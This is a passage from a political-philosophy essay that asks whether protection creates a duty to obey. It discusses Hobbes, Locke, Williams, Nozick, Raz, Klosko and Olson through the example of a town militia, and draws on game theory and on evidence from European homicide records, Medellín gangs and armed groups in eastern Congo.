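Cvijanović also doubts that an order offering only survival could last. Security may be a precondition of most things people want, but some people put other things first. In Sophocles's *Antigone*, King Creon forbids the burial of a dead rebel, and the rebel's sister tries to bury him anyway, knowing that the penalty is death. If Marta's brother had died fighting the militia and it would not let her bury him, the safety of her street might matter very little to her.

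Stanton defends Schmitt as a reader of Hobbes but thinks Schmitt misunderstood Hobbes's individualism. Hobbes wanted subjects to think of themselves both as the makers of authority and as bound by it. Stanton argues that critics see a contradiction in this because they recognise only two kinds of authority, that of a godlike superior and that of a servant of the people. He also argues that Hobbes cannot have meant that people literally create a state by exchanging promises, because Hobbes thought that even people who were never consulted must submit or remain at war. On Stanton's reading, Hobbes wanted people to think of themselves as if they had made such a covenant, and when enough of them do, they become one people with one ruler.

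Stanton also describes how protection and obedience reinforce each other. People obey a ruler they believe is powerful because they hope he will protect them, and their obedience makes him better able to do so. This plausibly explains how a militia of three hundred can keep order among five thousand residents. If the residents expect the militia to win, they feed its patrols and tell it where the looters are hiding, and with that help it wins. If they all stopped helping at once, the militia might lose the town within a week.

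But this only explains why a protector benefits when people believe they have a duty to obey. The belief could be useful to everyone in the town and still be false. Stanton's defence therefore supports Schmitt's reading of Hobbes more than it supports the duty premise.

### Justifying order to the people who live under it

Bernard Williams agreed with Hobbes that order comes first in politics, but denied that providing order is enough to justify a ruler. In an essay published after his death in *In the Beginning Was the Deed* (2005), he argued that a state must offer a justification of its power to each person it claims a right to coerce. He called this the basic legitimation demand. People want a state, he reasoned, because they want to escape terror and violence, and a state that terrorises some of them becomes a source of what they wanted to escape. His example was the helots, a population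 the Spartans held in bondage and openly treated as enemies. Sparta kept order effectively, but that gave the helots no reason to think its rule over them was rightful.

Williams did not require that everyone accept the justification, since a bandit might reject a good one. He also discounted acceptance produced by the ruler's own power. If the militia closes the newspaper and makes schoolchildren recite the story of how it saved the town, the children's later gratitude is poor evidence in the militia's favour.

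The militia can begin to justify its rule to Marta by pointing out that it stopped the looting. After a year, it would also need to explain why the same three hundred people still rule and why they need a tenth of her flour. If it had expelled the families who live on riverboats because it suspected a few of them of looting, it could not justify its rule to those families by pointing to the safe streets. Even if it could justify its rule to everyone, that would establish only that its rule was legitimate, not that Marta had a duty to obey each of its orders.

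The idea that rulers keep their rights only if they protect people also appears in international politics. In 2001 a commission sponsored by the Canadian government proposed the "responsibility to protect", under which states must protect their citizens from avoidable catastrophes such as mass murder and starvation. If a government is "unwilling or unable" to do so, the responsibility passes to other states. Matthes (2015), in *When security matters*, finds the philosophical basis of this principle in Hobbes. On her reading, a state that fails its people in this way loses its right to sovereignty, so outsiders who intervene do not violate the rule against interference.

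UN members endorsed a more cautious form of the principle in 2005. Their text covers genocide, war crimes, ethnic cleansing and crimes against humanity, and leaves any use of force for the Security Council to decide case by case. Most lawyers regard it as a political commitment rather than a new rule of law.

The principle makes a state's claims against outsiders depend on whether it protects its people, but it creates no duty to obey whoever protects them. In 2011 the Security Council authorised force to protect civilians in Libya, and French aircraft attacked the columns advancing on Benghazi. Nobody concluded that this obliged the people of Benghazi to obey the French air force. If looting in Marta's town had amounted to one of the four crimes, the old government would have had less reason to object to outside help, but that would not have given the militia a right to rule.

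### Benefits nobody asked for

Some philosophers have tried to derive a duty to obey from fairness. H. L. A. Hart (1955) and John Rawls (1964) argued that when people restrict their liberty for a joint scheme, those who benefit owe them similar restraint. A passenger who travels without a ticket takes advantage of everyone who paid. On this view, Marta would be taking advantage of her neighbours if she enjoyed safe streets and contributed nothing.

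Robert Nozick attacked the principle in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). In his best-known example, your neighbours set up a public address system and take turns running it for a day, playing records and telling amusing stories. You sometimes open your window and enjoy listening. After 138 days, your turn comes. Nozick thought you had no duty to give up the day, especially if the day is worth more to you than the entertainment was. He also argued that someone who gives you a book may not then take your money to pay for it, even if you have nothing better to spend the money on.

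In *Moral Principles and Political Obligations* (1979), A. John Simmons made the objection more precise by arguing that fairness binds people who accept benefits, but not people who merely receive them. People accept a benefit they can't easily avoid only if they take it willingly, know that other people's cooperation provides it and think it worth the burdens that come with it. In one of his examples, a man named Jones refuses to help his neighbours dig a well, then takes water from it at night. Jones owes a share of the work because he went out of his way to take the water. Marta merely receives the militia's protection, since she does nothing to get it. Simmons thought that most citizens are in her position, because they take public order for granted or think they have bought it with their taxes.

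Gratitude does not create a duty to obey. Simmons accepted that people may owe something to those who make sacrifices to help them, but they do not necessarily owe obedience. A lifeguard who pulls you from the sea deserves your thanks, and perhaps your help if he is ever in trouble, but the rescue does not give him the right to tell you how to live.

George Klosko defended the fairness argument in *The Principle of Fairness and Political Obligation* (1992). He thought Nozick's examples were persuasive because the benefits in them were trivial. People can live well without records and amusing stories, but they need physical security whatever else they want, so it is reasonable to presume they want it. Klosko argued that a scheme can bind people who never accepted it if it supplies goods that nobody can do without, the goods are worth what each person contributes, and the scheme shares the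 benefits and burdens fairly. If Marta keeps her flour, her neighbours have to feed the men who guard her shop.

Simmons answered that people can need a benefit without being members of the scheme that supplies it. Suppose Marta's street had planned its own night watch at half the cost, and the militia confiscated the watch's weapons. She needs security, but she didn't need the militia to provide it. Klosko's argument is much stronger if nobody else could have kept the town safe. But the militia can't simply point to the lack of alternatives when it removed them itself. The monopoly premise raises the question of whether a protector has to remove its rivals in order to protect anyone.

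Klosko's argument also implies that Marta owes her neighbours rather than the commander. The militia may be entitled to collect her flour on their behalf, as a club treasurer collects subscriptions. If the officers paid no tax and ate most of the bread, Klosko's third condition would fail and she would owe nothing.

### Following someone who judges better

Joseph Raz proposed a test of authority that requires neither consent nor a debt. In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), he argued that the normal way to justify authority over people is to show that they would act better on the reasons they already have if they accepted the authority's orders as binding than if they judged each case for themselves. He thought that orders should rest on those reasons. A justified order then replaces the reasons in a person's decision instead of being weighed against them. For example, two people who take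 a dispute to an arbitrator expect him to consider the reasons on both sides. Once he rules, they follow the ruling without reopening the argument.

The militia's curfew could pass this test. Marta already has good reason to stay alive and to avoid endangering the patrols. The militia has scouts upriver who can see raiders coming, while she can see only her own street. If she goes out whenever the night looks quiet, she will sometimes walk into a fight. She will do better by keeping the curfew every night, even though many nights will turn out to be safe.

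The militia does not have to know more than she does about every subject. If raiders break in, which street people use to escape may not matter much, as long as they do not all run into one another. The militia can set a route and make most people follow it, because it already controls the town. Raz thought political authority depends on this kind of practical power as well as good judgement.

Authority that passes Raz's test covers different matters for different people. He observed that an expert pharmacologist may not be subject to a government's authority over the safety of drugs, even if most other people are. A fisherman who has known the local sandbanks for thirty years would do worse by following the militia's orders about where to steer. Raz later added that on some matters, such as whom Marta marries, it is more important that people decide for themselves than that they decide correctly.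 The test would justify obedience on far more matters if the ruler were an AI system that judged nearly everything better than its subjects did.

Stephen Darwall objected that having good reason to follow someone's directions does not give that person standing to demand obedience. Marta might save more for her old age if she did whatever a skilled financial adviser told her. Ignoring him would be foolish, but it would not wrong him. Similarly, Raz's test might show that she should treat the curfew as binding without showing that she owes the militia obedience.

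The objection is weaker when other people's lives are at stake. Marta already has a duty not to endanger her neighbours, and if she breaks the curfew, a patrol could have to leave the bridge to rescue her. If obeying the curfew is the best way to carry out that duty, breaking it may wrong her neighbours, even if it does not wrong the commander.

### Three orders from the militia

The disagreements are clearest over particular orders. Suppose the militia orders Marta to stay indoors tonight because its scouts have seen raiders, to give a tenth of her flour to feed the patrols, and to hand over a neighbour who has criticised its commander. The table shows whether, on each view, each order gives her a duty to the militia, or to her neighbours through the militia, that she would not otherwise have. It leaves out Williams's demand and the responsibility to protect because neither is a theory of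 when individuals must obey.

| View | Stay in tonight | Give a tenth of her flour | Hand over the neighbour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allegiance by birth | No | No | No |
| Power to protect is enough | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Consent | Only if she has agreed to obey | Only if she has agreed to obey | Only if her agreement covers such orders |
| Schmitt | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Simmons | Only if she willingly accepts the patrols as a joint scheme | Only if she willingly accepts the patrols as a joint scheme | No |
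| Klosko | Yes, if the curfew is worth its cost and applies fairly | Yes, if everyone pays a fair share | No |
| Raz | Yes, if the scouts are reliable | Yes, if the militia organises the patrols better than the residents could | No |

The views that would require Marta to hand over her neighbour base her duty on the militia's power to protect her, but they give no good reason why that power should morally oblige her to obey. Klosko and Raz give better reasons, but only for orders related to keeping people safe, and their views can differ on those orders too. If the scouts are usually wrong, Marta has no duty to keep the curfew on Raz's view, but she might still have one on Klosko's, provided the militia's protection as a whole is worth the burdens it imposes.

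The premise that being protected creates a duty to obey is therefore too broad. Real protection that people did not ask for can give them a duty to contribute to a fair scheme or to follow reliable instructions in an emergency, but not a general duty to obey the protector.

The duty to contribute also weakens as the protector grows stronger. A militia of three hundred needs Marta's flour, and if she withholds it her neighbours must supply more. A ruler whose forces needed no help from the town would lose nothing if she withheld it, and her neighbours would not have to supply more. On grounds of fairness, a dominant controller strong enough to protect people without their help might therefore have the weakest claim to their contributions.

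## Why security is said to need a single unrivalled power

The militia that confiscated the night watch's weapons in Marta's town might argue that two armed groups in one town would sooner or later fight, and that residents were safer with only one. If this claim, the monopoly premise, is true, the militia had to disarm the watch in order to protect anyone, and it has a good answer to residents who say they never needed the militia.

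### Hobbes against divided power

In chapter 18 of *Leviathan*, Hobbes argued that the main powers of government are useless when separated. A ruler who keeps the courts but gives away the army cannot enforce a judgment. If he keeps the army but gives away the power to tax, he cannot pay his soldiers. If he gives up control of what preachers teach, they can frighten people into rebellion. He can safely give up lesser powers, such as minting coins. Hobbes blamed England's civil war on the belief that the king, Lords and Commons shared the essential powers.

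Hobbes was blunter in chapter 29, *Of Those Things That Weaken, or Tend to the Dissolution* (Standard Ebooks edition), writing that "powers divided mutually destroy each other". He described a government in which an assembly raises the money, one man commands the army, and laws need the consent of both and of a third body. Admirers called this mixed monarchy, but Hobbes thought it was three factions, whose disagreements would usually leave the government short of money. He compared it to a man he had seen with another man growing out of his side, and added that the comparison would have been exact if a third had been growing out of the other side.

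Hobbes also thought that limits on a ruler's power could cause wars. A king may accept less power than peace requires, hoping to take the rest back later. Taking it back then looks like a crime, and foreign rulers are glad to help the subjects who resist him. Hobbes's examples were the pope's support for Thomas Becket against Henry II and French support for the barons who rebelled against King John.

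Hobbes's more general argument is that if the law binds the sovereign, someone must be able to judge and punish him, and that person is then the real sovereign. If the law binds the new sovereign too, someone else must be able to punish that person, and so on without end. Hobbes expected that leaving the judgement to each subject would end in civil war.

The argument about judges shows that every dispute needs a final judge, but not that all disputes need the same one. A town could give one court the last word on land and another the last word on murder. Hobbes would ask who decides which court hears a killing over a boundary. The courts could follow a rule about that without anyone above them to enforce it, as long as they all accepted it. Hobbes doubted that such acceptance would survive a serious quarrel. The evidence from the United States, which has divided such powers since 1789, is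 mixed. Congress and the president have never gone to war with each other, but the federal government fought a civil war against eleven of the states.

### Nozick's competing protection agencies

Robert Nozick reaches a similar conclusion in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* without a covenant. He begins with people who have rights but no government. They may defend themselves and punish anyone who wrongs them. Neighbours first band together for defence. But every member is always on call, and quarrelsome members drag the rest into their disputes, so some people start businesses that sell protection to subscribers.

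Suppose a subscriber to one agency accuses a subscriber to another of stealing her horse, and each agency believes its own client. Nozick described three ways such conflicts might go. The agencies may fight until one regularly wins, and the loser's clients then switch to the winner. Each may win near its own headquarters, and people then move or change agency until a border separates the two agencies' clients. Or the agencies may be evenly matched, tire of expensive battles and agree to let a third party rule on their disputes. Nozick thought that in every case almost everyone in an area would end up under one system for settling disputes. He called the agency or federation that ran it a dominant protective association.

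He gave another reason for expecting one agency to dominate. A person with the second-best car on the market can still drive to work, but the value of protection depends on how strong other people's protectors are. Customers therefore tend to leave weaker agencies for the strongest one, which makes the weaker ones weaker still.

In Nozick's account, the dominant association then forbids outsiders from punishing its clients by methods it considers unreliable. He thought it must compensate those outsiders, probably by protecting them too. By then it is a minimal state, although nobody set out to create one or promised to obey it.

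The usual objection is that agencies might keep arbitrating. Libertarian critics, including the economist Murray Rothbard, argued that agencies which accept the same arbitrator remain separate, just as two companies do when they take a contract dispute to the same judge. David Friedman had argued in *The Machinery of Freedom* (1973) that agencies might prefer arbitration because battles are expensive and guards demand higher wages for fighting them. An agency that settles its disputes peacefully can therefore charge its customers less.

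Tyler Cowen, another economist, replied in *Law as a Public Good* (1992) that arbitration works only if the agencies can punish one that ignores a ruling, for example by refusing to deal with it. Agencies that can cooperate this closely could also shut out new competitors and raise prices. Their customers would then face a cartel that behaved much like a state.

Even if Cowen is right, such a cartel differs from the general in the valley, because its members could resist any one of them that tried to rule alone, whereas nobody can resist the general. Two of Nozick's three outcomes, outright victory and a division of territory, put people under a dominant controller. The third, arbitration, does so only if the agencies come to act as one.

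### A game with an enforcer

The case for an enforcer can be modelled as a game between two neighbouring farmers, Ines and Tomas, who have no government. Each can hold back or raid the other. The table gives Ines's payoff first, then Tomas's.

| | Tomas holds back | Tomas raids |
|---|---|---|
| Ines holds back | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| Ines raids | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

Ines does better by raiding whether or not Tomas raids. Raiding gets her 4 instead of 3 if he holds back, and 1 instead of 0 if he raids. Tomas is in the same position, so both raid and each gets 1, when each could have had 3 if both had held back. Promising to hold back would not help, because each would still gain by breaking the promise. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

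Suppose an enforcer detects each raid with probability *d* and fines the raider *F*, so that the average fine per raid is *dF*. Against a peaceful neighbour, raiding then yields 4 − *dF*, compared with 3 for holding back. Against a neighbour who raids, it yields 1 − *dF*, compared with 0 for holding back. If *dF* is greater than 1, each farmer does better by holding back, whatever the other does. An enforcer who catches half of all raiders therefore needs a fine above 2, and one who catches a tenth of them needs a fine above 10. Nobody can take more from a raider than he has to lose, so an enforcer who rarely catches anyone may not be able to deter raids.

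The enforcer might also fine innocent people. If he wrongly fines a peaceful farmer with probability *e*, holding back is better than raiding only when (*d* − *e*) × *F* exceeds 1. Suppose he catches 50% of raiders but also fines 40% of peaceful farmers. The fine must then be above 10, so wrongful fines cost a peaceful farmer more than 4 on average. This leaves her with less than −1, whereas she would have got 1 if everyone raided and there were no enforcer. An enforcer with poor information can therefore stop the raids and still leave people worse off than they were without him.

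The enforcer has no choices or payoffs in the game, and *d* and *F* describe only what he does to other people. If he also took 1.5 from each farmer every year, both would still prefer his rule to raiding, since they would keep 1.5 instead of 1. But nothing in the game prevents him from taking 2.5, which would leave them only 0.5. The game shows why the farmers would want an enforcer, but it assumes the delivery premise and so cannot support it. The economist Mancur Olson's account of a bandit who settles down and taxes his victims was one attempt to give the enforcer interests of his own.

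The game does not require an enforcer without rivals either, since two agencies could together make *dF* greater than 1. But if each agency can raid the other, they face the same choice as the farmers, with nobody to fine them.

But agencies usually expect to deal with each other again. Suppose that each year they have a probability *p* of meeting again the next year, and that each holds back until the other raids and then raids every year afterwards. Holding back yields an expected total of 3/(1 − *p*). Raiding at once yields 4 in the first year and 1 in each later one, for an expected total of 4 + *p*/(1 − *p*). Holding back is better if *p* is above one third. Agencies with a reasonable chance of meeting again could therefore keep the peace without anyone above them, as Friedman expected. The argument fails if one raid can destroy the other side, because the victim cannot retaliate.

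Some theorists think a prisoner's dilemma is the wrong model. *Escaping the State of Nature* (Long 2019) compares these payoffs with those of a stag hunt, which the philosopher Brian Skyrms considers a better model of the social contract. In the stag hunt, each side gets 4 if both hold back, while a side that raids a peaceful neighbour gets only 3. Ines would then hold back if she thought Tomas was more likely than not to do the same. People in this position need reassurance more than punishment, and a mediator they both trusted might reassure them without an army.

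### Seven centuries of homicide

The longest-running evidence on whether a monopoly of force reduces violence comes from homicide records. *Long-Term Historical Trends in Violent Crime* (Eisner, 2003) collects about 390 estimates of homicide rates in Europe before national statistics began. One early source, a London court roll from 1278, lists 145 killings over 25 years in a city of perhaps 40,000 people, or about 15 per 100,000 a year. Average rates across western Europe fell steeply after the fifteenth century.

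| Period | Average homicides per 100,000 people a year |
|---|---|
| 13th and 14th centuries | 32 |
| 15th century | 41 |
| 16th century | 19 |
| 17th century | 11 |
| 18th century | 3.2 |
| 19th century | 2.6 |
| 20th century | 1.4 |

The timing varied between countries. England's average had already fallen to 7 in the sixteenth century, when Italy's was 47. Italy's rate was still 12 between 1850 and 1874.

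The early figures are rough. Within any one century, the highest estimates are typically about ten times the lowest, and the medieval ones come mainly from larger towns. *Hard numbers*, a reassessment of the long-term decline, points out that the method assumes authorities recorded most killings. In Amsterdam, perhaps only a tenth of killings led to a suspect appearing in court. Incomplete records would make the early rates too low, so the real decline may have been steeper. Better medicine explains some of the fall, since many people who once died of their wounds would now survive, but most researchers think it made little difference before the late nineteenth century. Charts can also make the record look more precise than it is. Our World in Data's *Homicide rates across Western Europe* (2026) uses a later version of Eisner's figures and plots the estimate for a whole period as a single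 point at the period's middle year.

These doubts are probably too small to overturn a fall of at least tenfold. The figures have a more serious limitation for the monopoly premise. They come from inquests, court records and crime or death statistics, and cover killings that authorities treated as crimes, so they leave out soldiers killed in their rulers' wars and people the state executed. Like the game, they measure only how safe people were from one another, not from their protector.

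### Whether stronger states caused the decline

In the 1930s, the sociologist Norbert Elias offered an explanation close to Hobbes's. He argued that kings gradually took the right to use violence away from nobles, while trade made people more dependent on one another. Both changes rewarded people who could control their tempers, and the habit spread from royal courts to everyone else.

The law changed in roughly this way. In late fourteenth-century Zurich, a butcher named Welti Oechen stabbed to death another butcher who had called his family villains. The judges considered the killing honourable, and Oechen paid the victim's family a fine and went on living respectably. By the seventeenth century, courts across Europe were treating such killings as serious crimes for the state to punish.

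But homicide did not fall fastest where states were strongest. Eisner cites the historian Robert Muchembled, who pointed out that it fell early in the Low Countries, a loose association of largely independent units. England had few armed men to enforce the king's will, whereas some Italian cities had one police officer for every 145 to 800 inhabitants and remained very violent. The historian Randolph Roth found that a sudden fall in homicide in New England coincided with growing solidarity among the colonists rather than with stronger courts or better policing. That solidarity was based partly on shared hostility towards Native Americans and the French.

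Eisner concluded that the decline fits growing trust and acceptance of the state better than it fits growing coercion. This explanation is tentative too, because historians mostly developed their theories after seeing the trend, and the spread of schooling, Protestantism and new habits of work overlapped with the growth of the state. The Violence Research Centre at Cambridge, which hosts Eisner's project, acknowledges the causes remain controversial.

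Homicide rates rose in the late twentieth century. In England the average went from 0.7 per 100,000 people between 1950 and 1974 to 1.2 between 1975 and 1994, with no comparable loss of state power. *Modernity Strikes Back* (Eisner, 2008) notes that several historians consider the rise a minor deviation from a much longer decline. Even so, a state can keep its monopoly and become worse at preventing killings.

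### When the state has rivals in Medellín

Medellín, a prosperous Colombian city of 2.6 million people, has a professional government and more than 350 small gangs known as combos. Most combos make their money from selling drugs, but many also settle quarrels, punish thieves and charge residents for protection. In *Gang rule*, Blattman, Duncan and colleagues (2024) asked whether bringing the state closer would push the combos out.

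The study used a 1987 change to the city's map, when the council divided 6 districts into 16, each with its own police station and offices for settling disputes. Some blocks near the new borders then had to rely on a headquarters further away, while similar blocks across the street kept a closer one. Over the following decades the city expanded its security services, and the number of police officers per 1,000 residents rose from 1.4 in 1983 to 3.6 in 2017. If the state displaces gangs, the blocks closer to its headquarters should have ended up with less gang rule.

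In 2019 the researchers asked nearly 7,000 residents and businesses how often the state and the combo responded to problems such as robberies, drunken fights and unpaid debts. They then compared pairs of blocks within 300 metres of a new border. The table shows the estimated effect of being 400 metres closer to the state's headquarters, roughly the median difference.

| What residents reported | State | Combo |
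|---|---|---|
| How often it responded to problems | 11% higher, but not statistically significant | 24% higher |
| How easy it was to reach and how fast it came | 12% higher | 18% higher |

Greater state presence led gangs to govern more instead of displacing their protection. The increase was largest in locations likely to have high drug profits. Gang leaders said in interviews that keeping a street calm gives the police less reason to visit, which helps drug sales. A gang with valuable drug corners near a police station therefore has more to lose from a street brawl.

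The study has important limits. Nobody had measured gang rule block by block before 2019, so the researchers could not check that paired blocks started out with similar levels of it. They compared small differences in distance within one city, and under their theory a very large increase in state power could drive gangs out. They also measured who responds to trouble rather than how much violence people suffer, so the results do not establish that two protectors keep a street as safe as one. In a separate experiment, the city increased its non-police presence in dozens of small neighbourhoods for two years. On average, this changed neither the quality of government nor how legitimate residents thought it was, and the researchers saw no sign that gangs reacted.

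Residents were divided about living under two protectors. Only 46% agreed that their neighbourhood would be better off without the combo, and some of the others feared what might replace it. But about half of respondents expected threats or assaults if someone refused to pay the combo's fee, and combos sometimes sided with whoever had hired them.

Relations between the combos resemble those in Cowen's cartel. Each combo usually has a fixed territory. Between 17 and 19 larger, mafia-like groups supply the combos with drugs, help them coordinate prices and regulate conflicts between neighbouring combos. This arrangement limits fighting between armed groups without merging them, but residents cannot choose which gang runs their street.

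### One power or enforceable common rules

The evidence supports the need for enforceable common rules better than it supports the need for a single unrivalled power. In the game, raiding stops when raiders stand to lose enough from it, no matter how many enforcers impose the losses. Homicide fell early in the Low Countries without a strong central state. Medellín has kept some order, though not always fair order, with more than one armed protector. None of this suggests that people can do without enforcement, and Hobbes was right that enforcement fails when enforcers go to war with each other. Weber's monopoly on the right to use force could exist under rules that several bodies enforce together, but the monopoly premise also requires one agent to be too strong for the others to resist.

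The claim that security needs a single unrivalled power is most plausible where one attack could destroy a rival, because the prospect of future dealings then does little to deter an attack. Supporters of a world state argue that countries with nuclear weapons are in this position. But removing the most destructive weapons is different from removing every rival. For example, five neighbouring towns could give up their cannon and keep their constables, so that no town could destroy another but each could still resist a bully. Someone would still have to check that no town had hidden a cannon, and the inspectors would need enough force to search a town that refused to let them in.

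## Who protects subjects from their protector

Any protector strong enough to keep people safe is also strong enough to harm them. Inspectors who can search a town for a hidden cannon can also rob it, and a general whose army keeps bandits out of a valley could use it to burn every orchard he defends. John Locke thought this was a decisive objection to absolute government.

### Locke's lion and Hobbes's reply

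In section 93 of the *Second Treatise*, Locke accepted that an absolute ruler gives his subjects laws and judges to settle their quarrels with one another, but pointed out that they have no judge for a quarrel with the ruler. He found it absurd that people leaving the state of nature would put everyone under the law except one man, who would keep all his natural liberty and gain an army. He compared them to people who take care to avoid polecats and foxes but "think it safety, to be devoured by lions".

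A farmer can bar the door against a neighbour who steals hens, or call for help, but neither precaution works against a general. Locke concluded that people would be safe only when they placed lawmaking in a collective body whose members had to obey its laws. *Conceptualising a protection of liberal constitutionalism post 9/11* (Turner, 2020) explains that Locke also thought a government that invades its subjects' property forfeits its authority, and that people may act to prevent such abuse before it is complete.

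Hobbes had already answered a similar complaint at the end of chapter 18 of *Leviathan*. He argued that the worst any government does to its people is almost nothing compared with the miseries of civil war. He added that rulers gain nothing by weakening their subjects, because a ruler's strength depends on theirs. He blamed heavy taxes mostly on subjects whose unwillingness to pay for their own defence forced rulers to collect what they could in peacetime. In chapter 19 he wrote that no king can be rich or secure if his people are too poor or divided to fight a war.

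Under the argument from strength, a king has a reason to care about his people as a whole, but much less reason to care about any one of them. A king with a million subjects can ruin a baker and lose almost nothing. Hobbes admitted that a monarch could strip a subject of everything to enrich a favourite, but replied that an assembly could do the same and would have more favourites to enrich. Locke did not dispute that rulers benefit from healthy subjects. He wrote that anyone who loves his own profit will stop his animals from hurting each other, since they "labour and drudge only for his pleasure and advantage". A ruler with the same motive may still harm his subjects when he profits from it.

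Hobbes's argument from civil war compares absolute government with no government, whereas Locke wanted a government that had to obey the law. The only reply open to Hobbes is that such a government would collapse into civil war. Even his own comparison depends on how much harm governments do at their worst, and he wrote long before the mass killings by twentieth-century governments.

### Protection as a racket

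*War Making and State Making as Organized Crime* (Tilly, 1985) defines a racketeer as someone who creates a danger and then charges people to reduce it. Someone who protects others from a danger he does not control is a legitimate protector, especially if he charges no more than his competitors would. A general who taxes towns to keep out bandits is therefore a legitimate protector, but he would be a racketeer if he charged them extra to keep his own soldiers out of their barns.

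Tilly thought that many governments operate much like racketeers, because they exaggerate or invent threats of war while their own taxes and repression are often the largest current threats to their citizens' livelihoods. He borrowed the economic historian Frederic Lane's method of calculating a ruler's gain. If a prince spends 50 holding off enemies and keeping his subjects in line but collects 75 in taxes, he keeps 25 as tribute. Lane expected a government that its citizens really controlled to keep both costs and tribute low, and a self-interested monarch to make the tribute as large as possible. Officers who ran the government for themselves would also raise their own pay, so the accounts might show little tribute even though the subjects were paying a great deal.

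Tilly's main historical claim was that European rulers built states as a by-product of trying to win wars. They needed money and men, and when people resisted vigorously enough, rulers conceded rights, courts of appeal and representative assemblies. On this account, subjects gained protection from their rulers by bargaining over what the rulers needed. Tilly called his argument tentative and wrote that it came with "no evidence worthy of the name", though it grew out of his historical work on European states.

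A protector may also gain from keeping threats alive. Da Silva (2022), in *Cyber security and the Leviathan*, draws on Hannah Arendt's reading of Hobbes to argue that a state that exchanges protection for obedience loses its hold on people who no longer fear anything. Da Silva notes that Hobbes never recommended inventing threats. But Hobbes did accuse the clergy of something similar, remarking that people who fear ghosts will respect anyone who can make the holy water that drives ghosts away.

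The argument identifies a motive but does not show how often rulers act on it. Da Silva's evidence comes from interviews with 21 security chiefs and other business leaders, so it does not test the claim about states. A ruler who lets a real threat grow risks losing to it, so exaggerating a threat is safer. The general might report five hundred bandits beyond the pass when there are only fifty. The towns could check his count if they had their own scouts, but he might well forbid anyone else to cross the pass, saying it is too dangerous.

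### Why a bandit might settle down

In *Dictatorship, Democracy, and Development* (1993), Olson tried to explain why a selfish ruler would protect anyone. He began with China in the 1920s, when warlords controlled much of the country. One of them, Feng Yu-hsiang, taxed the people in his territory heavily but used his army to suppress bandits, and most people there apparently preferred him to the bandits.

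Olson called a ruler like Feng a stationary bandit. A roving bandit takes whatever he finds, because anything he leaves behind will go to the next gang. People who expect this produce very little. A bandit who controls a territory and means to stay can collect more over time by taking only part of each harvest, so that farmers have a reason to plant again. He also gains by stopping other thieves and murderers, because their victims are his taxpayers. Olson compared him to a rancher who protects and waters his cattle. The comparison is very close to Locke's, but Olson used it to explain why people are better off under such a ruler than under anarchy.

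Olson described two limits on a selfish ruler's care for his subjects. The ruler raises taxes until a further increase would reduce his revenue, and he pays for protection only if his share of the benefit covers the cost. Suppose he takes a third of all income, and a watchtower costing 40 would save crops worth 90. The ruler and his subjects together would gain 50, but he would collect only 30 in extra taxes, so he does not build it.

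Tyler Cowen objected in Marginal Revolution's *Are stationary bandits better?* (2006) that Olson treats such rulers roughly as profit-maximisers, and that Stalin and Mao were not. Olson did allow for rulers who want military power or prestige, and a ruler who wants a large army still needs productive subjects to pay for it. But a ruler who wants to get rid of a whole class of people may accept a smaller harvest to do so. The theory is therefore better at predicting the behaviour of greedy rulers than that of fanatical ones.

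### Taxing for ever or seizing everything once

Suppose the general can collect 30 a year in taxes for ever, starting now, or seize everything the towns own, worth 250, and receive nothing afterwards. His choice depends on his discount factor, meaning how much a coin next year is worth to him compared with a coin today. If it is 0.9, next year's 30 is worth 27 to him now, the following year's 24.3, and so on. The whole series is worth 30/(1 − 0.9), or 300.

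| Discount factor | Value of taxing for ever | Value of seizing once | What he does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 300 | 250 | Protects the towns |
| 0.88 | 250 | 250 | Has no preference |
| 0.8 | 150 | 250 | Seizes everything |

The rulers at the top and bottom of the table may be equally greedy and equally patient, because the discount factor also includes the chance of still being in power. If a general values a coin next year at 0.95 of a coin today and has a 95% chance of keeping his position each year, his discount factor is about 0.9. If rumours of a coup reduce that chance to 84%, his discount factor falls to about 0.8, and he starts robbing the towns he had been protecting.

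This favours a dominant controller, since a ruler whom nobody can remove has more reason to think about the distant future. Olson thought that subjects had good reason to sincerely wish their king a long life, and that a king who cared about his heirs would look further ahead. But a ruler without rivals can still grow old, fall ill or quarrel with his heir. Even at 0.9, the general seizes everything once the towns' property is worth more than ten years of taxes, so the towns may endanger themselves by saving. A ruler who no longer needed his subjects' work would lose even less by seizing their property.

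The towns also cannot see his discount factor, and Olson pointed out that no autocrat's promise is completely believable, because he can overrule any judge. This commitment problem hurts honest rulers too. Suppose the general's discount factor is 0.9 and he intends to keep his word, but the farmers are afraid and plant fewer trees, so taxes fall to 20 a year. Those taxes are worth only 200 to him. If the towns still have 250 for him to seize, the farmers' fear has made seizing it more profitable than continuing to tax them.

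### Armed groups in eastern Congo

Historical examples of warlords are easy to cherry-pick. The economist Raúl Sánchez de la Sierra ran a more careful test in *On the Origins of the State* (2020), using changes in mineral prices in eastern Congo. He and local researchers interviewed residents of several hundred mines and villages to reconstruct where armed groups had settled since the mid-1990s and what they had taxed.

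In 2000, demand from electronics makers pushed the price of coltan up roughly sixfold. Coltan ore is bulky and hard to hide, so an armed group that controls the road from a mine can tax almost every sack. If Olson was right, armed groups should have settled at coltan mines when the price rose. Sánchez de la Sierra compared these mines with other places before and after the price rise and found that armed groups settled at the mines, set up illegal customs posts and provided protection.

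He used gold as a second test because miners can hide it in their clothes. When the gold price rose, armed groups tended to settle in the villages where miners spent their money. There they taxed people and set up simple administrations. He also found that people were better off where a militia or the Congolese army had settled in this way, but he concluded that the benefit depends on what the armed group wants.

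The design is stronger than a comparison of peaceful and violent villages, since world prices did not depend on conditions at any one mine. But it relies on people's memories of events more than ten years earlier. The armed groups also had rivals nearby, so the study cannot show how a group with no rivals would have behaved.

*Resource Cursed or Policy Cursed?* (Dominic Parker and Bryan Vadheim, 2017) examines what happens when a bandit loses his reason to stay. A 2010 United States law discouraged companies from buying minerals that might finance armed groups in Congo, which reduced what those groups could earn by taxing mines. The paper finds that looting of civilians then increased. This is roughly what the tax-or-seize example predicts when the yearly tax falls and the value of seizing does not. It also suggests that this kind of protection lasts only as long as it is profitable.

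### Killings by governments

The homicide records that show violence falling in Europe leave out people killed by governments. In *Death by Government* (1994), the political scientist R. J. Rummel estimated that governments killed about 169 million people outside combat between 1900 and 1987, compared with about 38 million who died fighting in wars. His total covers massacres, executions, deaths in camps and famines he considered deliberate. He attributed about 138 million of the deaths to totalitarian governments and 2 million to democracies. He later raised the total to 262 million for the whole century, mainly by adding deaths under colonial rule and in China's famine of 1958 to 1962.

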